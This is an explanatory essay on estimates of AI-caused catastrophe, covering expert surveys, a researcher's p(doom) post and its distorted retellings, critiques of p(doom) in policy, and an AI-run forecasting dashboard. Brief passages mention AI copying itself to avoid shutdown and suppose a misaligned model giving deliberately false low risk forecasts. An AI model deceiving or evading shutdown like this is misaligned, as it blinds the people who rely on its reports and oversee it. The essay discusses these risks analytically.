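Any single figure for the whole group would be nearly meaningless. The arithmetic mean of the two final medians is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean, the kind of average used in the Living Planet Index, is about 1.5 per cent. A median of all 22 answers would be no better, because one extra sceptic or worried expert could move it from one camp's range to the other's. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) presents split opinions better, by showing every respondent's answer side by side in one chart.

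A single figure would also leave out what the camps agreed on. Both saw a chance of around 90 per cent that AI would outperform humans in most economically important fields by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried experts' was 40 per cent. Their main disagreements were about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

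### The effect of choosing the respondents

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a higher median, between 40 and 60 per cent, among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began.

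| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

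The surveys asked different questions, and the one for safety leaders, as published, doesn't limit the cause to AI. But much of the range probably comes from who answered. People who think AI might destroy humanity are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and summit organisers are then more likely to invite them. The 59 also include only people who agreed to share their answers publicly.

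The safety leaders may still be right, since they have probably thought about the question more than most AI researchers have. Their 25 per cent is good evidence of what people in that community believe, but a newspaper would be misreading it if it reported that "experts" see a one in four chance of extinction. The figure also doesn't show that AI researchers' fears have risen fivefold since 2023.

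### AI has advanced faster than forecasters expected

In the 2023 survey, researchers collectively gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Three years later, in November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

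Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress generally, not just in one early case. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent on the basis of their track record, which comes mostly from other subjects.

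A forecaster who is wrong about when powerful AI will arrive can still be right about whether it will kill everyone, so we can't infer from a mistake about timing that forecasters underestimated the risk by any particular amount. The sceptics in the 22-person study already expected such AI this century and gave a low figure mainly for other reasons.

Still, faster AI progress could raise the risk this century even on the sceptics' own assumptions. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and they spread their 30 per cent chance of terrible outcomes over a thousand years. If the same developments came much sooner, some of that 30 per cent would fall before 2100. There would also be less time to make AI safe.

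Years of rapid progress without dangerous behaviour would be evidence for the sceptics. The worried experts said they would be less concerned if, by 2030, evaluators such as METR had not found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Most of the study's short-term questions will have answers by then, but the institute leaves open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side is more accurate about 2030.

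## One researcher's estimate in September 2026: more than 10 per cent within a decade

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers call an estimate like his a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It became one of the most widely repeated AI risk figures of the year, although it was one person's guess, while survey figures combine the guesses of hundreds of researchers. Within a month, one member of Congress had used it to demand a new federal agency, and another had used it to accuse Anthropic's chief executive of spreading panic.

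### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training an AI model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and can make itself more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to build superintelligence before a less responsible rival did.

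The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though not fake. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about what other people think could happen, and it contains no percentage.

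Hubinger gave a number within hours. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which called Coxon correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to find one. He described the risk from existing models as "low", according to GDN Online. He worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself, but did not explain how it would then kill everyone.

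Hubinger's estimate is more specific than most. It concerns the death of all humans, whereas the AI Impacts surveys also counted severe disempowerment, and it covers a fixed period ending in September 2036. But "more than 10 per cent" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11 per cent or 60 per cent. Hubinger also didn't say what he assumed companies and governments would do over those ten years.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Nolan quoted the sentence without the bracketed words, as did Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Journalists had similarly left out disempowerment when they reported the survey results.

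### Why this warning spread

Fortune (2026) counted the resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. This time, a senior employee who was staying at the company had publicly agreed with the warning. By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to another Fortune article (2026).

Some critics suspected a marketing stunt, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a company may look more valuable if its product seems powerful enough to end the world. This is a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour, since he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be unlikely to attract them.

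Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives Hinton's own range as 10 to 20 per cent and quotes him telling CNN a month earlier that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". By his own account, then, he was comparing the researcher's guess with his own.

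### How the estimate changed in the retelling

Many journalists reported the figure accurately. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept "more than", and a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), quoted Hubinger directly. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* described the number as a personal estimate, not an official Anthropic one.

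Other accounts changed the chance, the deadline or the person. They include *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) in SFist, a San Francisco news site, and two articles on technology sites, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) and *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) and Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* contain similar errors. The congressman Ro Khanna gave his own version of the estimate in a Substack post (Khanna, 2026).

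| Version | Whose warning | Chance | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Coxon, on what AI developers believe | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Maxwell, headline | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years |
| Maxwell, opening | Hubinger | 10%, "without proper safeguards" | In the future |
| Chen, headline | Coxon | 10% | By 2030 |
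| Leong, headline | The researcher who quit | None given | By 2036 |
| The News International, subheading | Hubinger | More than 10% | "Within the decade" |
| Novara Media, headline | Coxon | None given | "Within a decade" |
| Khanna | The "lead AI safety researcher", who "just resigned" | 10% | None given |

The two deadlines were easy to confuse because both men used the word "decade". Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, or a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Chen's headline therefore gave more than double that risk for the next four years. Hubinger may have thought the risk before 2030 was even lower, since he considered the present risk low.

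Khanna's mistake matters more because he combined two men into a witness more alarming than either, a head of safety who calculated the odds and resigned. Coxon had given up his job and his equity, but he worked on pretraining and gave no estimate. The estimate came from Hubinger, who leads alignment research and did not resign.

Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" changes the estimate. Hubinger gave an overall chance, which presumably allows for the possibility that people develop good safeguards in time. If there were an even chance of that, and the safeguards removed the danger completely, an overall risk of 10 per cent would mean a 20 per cent risk without them. Maxwell's version sounds more cautious than Hubinger's post, but it understates how worried Hubinger was.

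The most hostile retelling was a title by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title presents an employee's fear as the company's intention, although Newport quotes the post itself correctly.

These errors are harder to excuse than those about the Living Planet Index, which is a geometric mean that takes a page to explain. Hubinger's estimate was one short sentence, and Maxwell and Chen copied it correctly into their articles, below headlines that were wrong.

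### Dario Amodei's 25 per cent

Journalists also cited an older figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

That phrase covers much more than extinction. In a 2023 podcast interview with Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. He included people misusing AI, AI causing conflict between countries, and failures of the AI itself, so a terrible war might count even if most of humanity survived it.

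But the Axios article gives Amodei's 25 per cent alongside Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction, as evidence that influential people had long shared Hubinger's view. A reader could easily conclude that Amodei thinks extinction more likely than Hinton does. Scribner words Amodei's figure more carefully, as a 10 to 25 per cent chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and explains that people disagree about what counts as doom. Scribner still lists it with Elon Musk's 20 per cent and the 99.99 per cent of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, which makes it easy for readers to rank the numbers.

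Amodei and Hubinger don't necessarily disagree. If Amodei's 25 per cent covers every kind of disaster, extinction might account for 1, 10 or 20 points of it.

### What politicians did with the number

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action that week. Solender reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, while Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a select committee. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Bernie Sanders arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September with Hinton and other experts, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

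Few of them seem to have needed the percentage. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the warnings to promote their proposed ban on superintelligence, but the statements that Common Dreams quotes mention no odds. They had announced the proposal on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

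A stronger claim in The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) has a similar problem. The article, published only four days after the resignation, credits Coxon's letter with uniting the senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. Senators with such different views probably needed more than four days to negotiate a bill, though the publicity may have helped them promote it.

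Khanna quoted his garbled version of the number and followed it with five demands: a federal agency for AI, certification of models before release, liability and compulsory insurance for AI agents, criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, and hearings with protection for whistleblowers. The figure made his list seem more urgent, but all five demands could be sensible whether the risk is 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

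The Republican senator Bernie Moreno used the same estimate for the opposite purpose. In a letter to Amodei on 5 October, he cited Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" and Amodei's 25 per cent as examples of an "alarmist approach". His quotations were more accurate than Khanna's. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product could lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk about how AI could strengthen national security.

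Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is one person's reaction, but it is some evidence that a frightening number can make a politician less willing to listen.

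### The case against using p(doom) in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered the ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate and found none of them adequate.

An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash by counting crashes among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of comparable cases a reference class. Nobody has one for superintelligence, because no species has built a machine more capable than itself. We could look instead at animals that humans have driven to extinction, or at earlier technologies that people feared and survived, but these comparisons give very different answers and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

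A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, yet astronomers can use asteroid orbits and the physics of impacts to estimate the danger. There is no comparable theory of how an AI system's abilities and goals lead to human deaths.

That leaves personal judgement, but extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. Nobody would be alive to score them after an extinction, and ten years of survival would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose you think it equally likely that Hubinger is right, with a risk of 10 per cent, or that a sceptic is right, with a risk of 0.1 per cent. The probability of humanity surviving to 2036 is 90 per cent on Hubinger's estimate and 99.9 per cent on the sceptic's. If humanity does survive, your confidence in Hubinger's estimate should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

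A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event never happens, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, even though the first probability is a hundred times the second. Forecasters could exaggerate every rare danger in this way and still have a fine record if they did well on the other questions.

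### Breaking the estimate into steps

A forecaster can make the guesswork more visible by splitting the question into steps. For AI to kill everyone by 2036 in the way Hubinger fears, someone has to build a superintelligence by then, its developers have to fail to control it, and the failure has to kill everyone rather than cause some smaller disaster. The forecaster estimates the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these chances to get an overall estimate.

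| | Superintelligence by 2036 | Control fails | Everyone dies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low guesses | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1.25% |
| Middle guesses | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10.5% |
| High guesses | 90% | 70% | 60% | 37.8% |

These inputs are invented, but none of them would sound absurd to AI researchers, and the highest result is 30 times the lowest. The exercise shows what people would have to argue about, but not which row is right. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence bears on the second step. He offered much less on the third, because he didn't explain how the deaths would happen.

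The method can underestimate the risk. Adding steps usually lowers the answer, because each step multiplies the result by a number below one, and it is easy to overlook other routes to the same disaster. For example, the table leaves out a person who uses AI to design a pandemic.

### Objections from Yudkowsky and Harford

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, but he argues that a p(doom) figure makes sense only as a conditional statement, because the outcome depends on what people do. The book he wrote with Nate Soares has a condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

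Two people can both be certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone and still give very different figures for p(doom). One is 95 per cent confident that governments will stop companies from building it, so her p(doom) is 5 per cent. The other thinks governments have only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, so his is 90 per cent. They agree about the technology and differ only about politics, yet a newspaper would call her an optimist and him a doomer. Her estimate is low only because she expects governments to act, so it would no longer hold if a minister took it as a reason not to.

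This seems to me the strongest objection to Hubinger's figure as a guide to policy. 

A government needs to know how much the risk would fall if it required tests, paused development or banned superintelligence, and it can't work that out from a single overall probability.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford complains that p(doom) starts the wrong conversation. Most of the September headlines were about odds and dates, which supports his complaint. But Coxon's argument was about who should be allowed to decide whether to build superintelligence, a question people can debate without agreeing on a probability.

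### What a stated number can do

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends numbers because they expose disagreements that words hide. In 1951, for example, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, which they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

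In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who was joining OpenAI's board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. He may have meant 2 per cent or 40. Hubinger's post at least rules out 2 per cent, so a sceptic who believes the risk is that low knows they disagree and can ask him why.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, people who hear only the public statements will underestimate how worried these executives and researchers are. Hubinger's figure is good evidence of what one well-informed person believes, though it does little to establish what will happen.

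A rough estimate can also justify precautions. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the chance of extinction would still be 1 per cent, which would justify a great deal of testing before companies release new models. A permanent ban is harder to justify because it would also give up whatever medicines and wealth a safe superintelligence could provide. Someone might reasonably support a ban if the risk were 10 per cent and oppose it if the risk were 0.1 per cent, and Hubinger's estimate is too uncertain to settle that choice.

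### Would you board the aircraft?

Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make the planes safe. Almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

This doesn't work as a comparison of numbers. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a one-in-ten crash rate would mean about 10,000 crashes a day, and everyone would soon know the estimate was right. Engineers can measure aircraft safety because they have so many flights to count, but Hubinger's 10 per cent is one person's belief about a single event over ten years.

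The comparison also understates part of the problem, because a nervous passenger can stay at the airport, but human extinction would kill even people who never use AI. On the other hand, Boeing could end the danger by grounding its new aircraft, but if Anthropic stopped work, its competitors would still be building the same technology.

The comparison is much better as an argument about the burden of proof. Aviation regulators keep a new aircraft on the ground until the manufacturer shows that it is safe, and nobody has to show that it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. By that standard, the most important part of Hubinger's post was his admission that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A regulator could ask the company for its plan, have outside experts examine it and check a year later whether it had improved, without deciding whether the chance of extinction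 was 1 per cent or 10.

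## The Automated AI Risk Outlook: a regularly updated probability of catastrophe

Hubinger's figure was one person's judgement on one day. In the same week, on 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that publishes new probabilities of catastrophe from AI models every week. AIRO is in some ways the closest thing AI has to a Living Planet Index, because the institute repeats it by a stated method and gives each number a definition and a date.

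At launch, the dashboard showed a 0.47 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 6 per cent chance by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's people, or roughly 800 million.

### How four AI models produce the number

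The institute first selects the four eligible AI models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, taking no more than one from each model family. The research group Epoch AI calculates these scores from models' results on many tests. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute's page for the project, explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute publishes each model's forecasts and combines them by taking the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the midpoint between the middle two.

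The models forecast catastrophes caused by AI, catastrophes from any cause, and the disempowerment of humanity through AI, each for periods ranging from the next six months to the rest of the century. Disempowerment has its own forecast, so the 6 per cent leaves out a future in which AI takes control without killing many people.

The dashboard also covers smaller harms from AI incidents, cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI. These can reach a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage. The institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death, which few readers would notice if they saw only a single percentage.

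### The readings beside those of human experts

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, included questions about similar catastrophes. The table compares the experts' median estimates with the dashboard's readings from 10 September.

| Catastrophe killing about 10% of people or more | AI models | Human experts |
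|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The questions differed somewhat. The panel counted a catastrophe if more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by its end. The models also had three more months of news. But the AI models' estimates differed from one another more than their median differed from the experts' figure. For 2050, Opus 5's estimate was 1.5 per cent, below the human figure, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5 per cent.

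The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. For slow progress, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. For rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure is more than 12 times higher.

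Forecasters at both ends of the range attributed the increase to faster progress leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### One dashboard, many headlines

An editor could take any of these headlines from the institute's launch announcement, and all of them would be accurate.

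| Possible headline | Figure behind it |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 risk over the next year | 0.01%, AI-caused, within 12 months |
| AI very unlikely to cause global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47%, AI-caused |
| AI models see 6% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6%, AI-caused |
| One in eight chance that AI kills hundreds of millions by 2100 | 12.3%, AI-caused |
| Nearly one in five chance of global catastrophe this century | 19%, any cause |
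| AI models put AI risk three times as high as experts do | 6% against 2%, by 2050 |
| Anthropic's model puts AI risk lower than experts do | 1.5% against 2%, by 2050 |

The first and fourth headlines differ only in the period they cover, but their figures are more than 1,200 times apart. The figures also imply that the risk is spread unevenly over time. It is 0.01 per cent for the first 12 months, then averages about 0.14 per cent a year until the end of 2030 and 0.29 per cent a year from 2031 to 2050, before falling by half for the rest of the century. A headline about 2030 therefore leaves out the years when the risk is highest, according to the models' estimates.

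The threshold also has a large effect on the estimate. The panel's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the superforecasters gave 70 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, called outcomes "catastrophic" if they involved losses such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion. Those experts judged that, without new precautions, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome within five years. That 10 per cent and AIRO's 0.47 per cent are mostly estimates of different things, but a newspaper could set them side by side and report a bitter dispute about AI catastrophe by 2030.

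### Does skill at ordinary questions carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its public test of forecasting. Some of the questions are generated from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

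*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also supports this for everyday questions. It found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus.

However, the superforecasters' side of the ForecastBench comparison is out of date. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute had already conceded that the forecasts were out of date and planned to collect new ones in the autumn.

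A more worrying objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. For market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment notes that the answers of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the test as of 11 August and found none that reliably beat the price. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so this result doesn't show that people forecast better. But no market offers a comparably good price on whether 800 million people will die, and a system that does well by adjusting good prices may do much worse without one.

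The record also comes mostly from other systems. The institute said that Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind developed the top-ranked ones, and AIRO uses no models from these developers. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The institute chooses AIRO's models by their general capability, which is a reasonable but indirect guide to forecasting skill.

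Even a perfect comparison on ordinary questions would not show whether a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe is accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts gave median probabilities of extinction from AI that were about eight times apart. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their short-range records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

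AIRO partly avoids this problem. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, which might reveal something about the larger risks. If the models' forecasts of AI incidents proved badly wrong within a few years, that would be a good reason to distrust their 6 per cent estimate. Accurate forecasts would be a weaker reason to trust it, because small and large disasters may have different causes. The panel expected its smaller event to come most often from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. By contrast, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 88 per cent of AI models' answers about human extinction or permanent disempowerment named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

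### Are four models four opinions?

Combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. AIRO's four models came from only two companies, and developers train their models on much of the same public text.

Kauk's study found that such answers can be similar across models. He asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question about extinction or disempowerment, without giving them web access. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0 to 70 per cent. Models released after early March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones.

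Kauk considers the models' answers unlikely to be independent judgements, since 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. He suggests that the answers may reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training that makes models behave as their developers want. If so, the agreement of 241 models on 10 per cent may add very little evidence beyond the human estimates they learned from.

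AIRO's web searches could reduce this problem by bringing in fresh evidence, or make it worse. A model that looks up the risk of an AI catastrophe may well find the estimates from the institute's expert panel, and perhaps last week's AIRO figure. Its forecast would then partly repeat the numbers that readers use to check it. The institute asks the models for their main sources, so outsiders could check for this repetition.

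Adding more models would not necessarily help. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the ten best bots did. The institute's choice of a few strong models is sensible, but readers should treat their median as closer to one or two opinions than four.

### What would a change in the number mean?

New models will replace the original four as they overtake them on Epoch's index, and a single replacement can change the median substantially. If the institute had replaced GPT-6 Astra with a model that gave the same 1.5 per cent forecast as Opus 5, the 2050 figure would have dropped from 6 per cent to between 3 and 3.75 per cent, depending on the two middle forecasts. If it had instead replaced Opus 5 with a model that gave the same forecast as GPT-6 Astra, the figure would have risen to between 6.75 and 7.5 per cent. In either case the figure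 would have moved without any change in the world, much as the Living Planet Index did in 2024 when its researchers removed non-native species.

Such changes may also tend to move the figure in one direction. Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates of risk. A typical model gave about 7 per cent at the cheapest end and 13 per cent at the most expensive. Newer models did not give higher estimates once he allowed for price and other differences. If AIRO's models follow the same pattern, its figure could rise simply because more capable models are added. The new figure might be more accurate, but the rise would not show that the danger had grown.

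Changes in AI risk are unusually hard to separate from changes in the ensemble of models that estimates it. Releasing a more capable model may increase the real danger, and that model may then join the ensemble. The institute could measure the effect of a replacement by running the old and new ensembles in the same week and publishing both results. It can't fairly run the new ensemble on last year's questions, because the new models may have learned what happened since.

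A small weekly movement in AIRO could also be random noise. Kauk asked each model his question five times, and nearly half of the variation among single answers came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting. Averaging the five runs removed most of this noise. AIRO's models do research on the web, which may make their answers more or less stable than those Kauk collected.

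The fixed dates are also a problem, because a probability of catastrophe "by the end of 2030" covers less time every week. If the danger stayed the same each year, the 0.47 per cent would fall to about 0.36 per cent after a year and to 0.11 per cent by the end of 2029, and a newspaper could report that AI was becoming safer. The 12-month forecast avoids this because its deadline moves with each update, but at 0.01 per cent it is so small that few readers would notice if it doubled.

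### Forecasts with an "if" in them

AIRO's conditional forecasts come closer to what a government needs. Each model first predicts the top score on Epoch's index six months ahead. It then estimates the risk if AI advances faster than it predicted, to a score it gave only a one in four chance of being exceeded. On 10 September, the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. Assuming the faster progress raised the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

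Alexander, who interviewed staff at the institute, reports that about a year earlier it had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the models had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead a policymaker about causes. Suppose AI advances unusually fast in worlds where companies spend more and governments regulate less. The risk may then be higher partly because regulation is weak, so the factor of 1.42 doesn't measure how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

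The models must also predict AI progress, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Alexander gives the example that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5 per cent. If the models still underestimate progress, AIRO's unconditional figures are probably too low, because both the models and the human panel forecast higher risk when progress is faster.

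The launch white paper includes preliminary forecasts for different policies. Such forecasts could eventually answer Yudkowsky's objection that a single p(doom) hides what people will do, but making them requires the skills that the models have demonstrated least.

### Should AI systems estimate the danger of AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI and decide how to train the models AIRO uses to forecast AI's dangers. Either company's training choices could lower or raise its models' forecasts, even if it didn't intend to affect the dashboard. The launch figures show no obvious sign of bias. The lowest forecast for 2050 came from a model made by Anthropic, whose chief executive is known for warning about AI, but one forecast isn't enough to show how training affected it.

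A model could also give a false answer deliberately. If an AI system had goals that conflicted with people's, a low estimate of AI risk might help it, and the dashboard would be least reliable when people most needed it. Kauk's finding that more capable models give higher estimates is mildly reassuring, but he warns that a model's output is not a belief and that price is an imperfect measure of capability.

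The institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human forecasts. It publishes its human panel's figures, so readers who see 6 and 2 per cent together at least know that the estimate depends on which forecasters it uses. The models' written reasons also help, because an expert can check their sources and arguments without knowing whether the models are trustworthy.

### How people have used the figures so far

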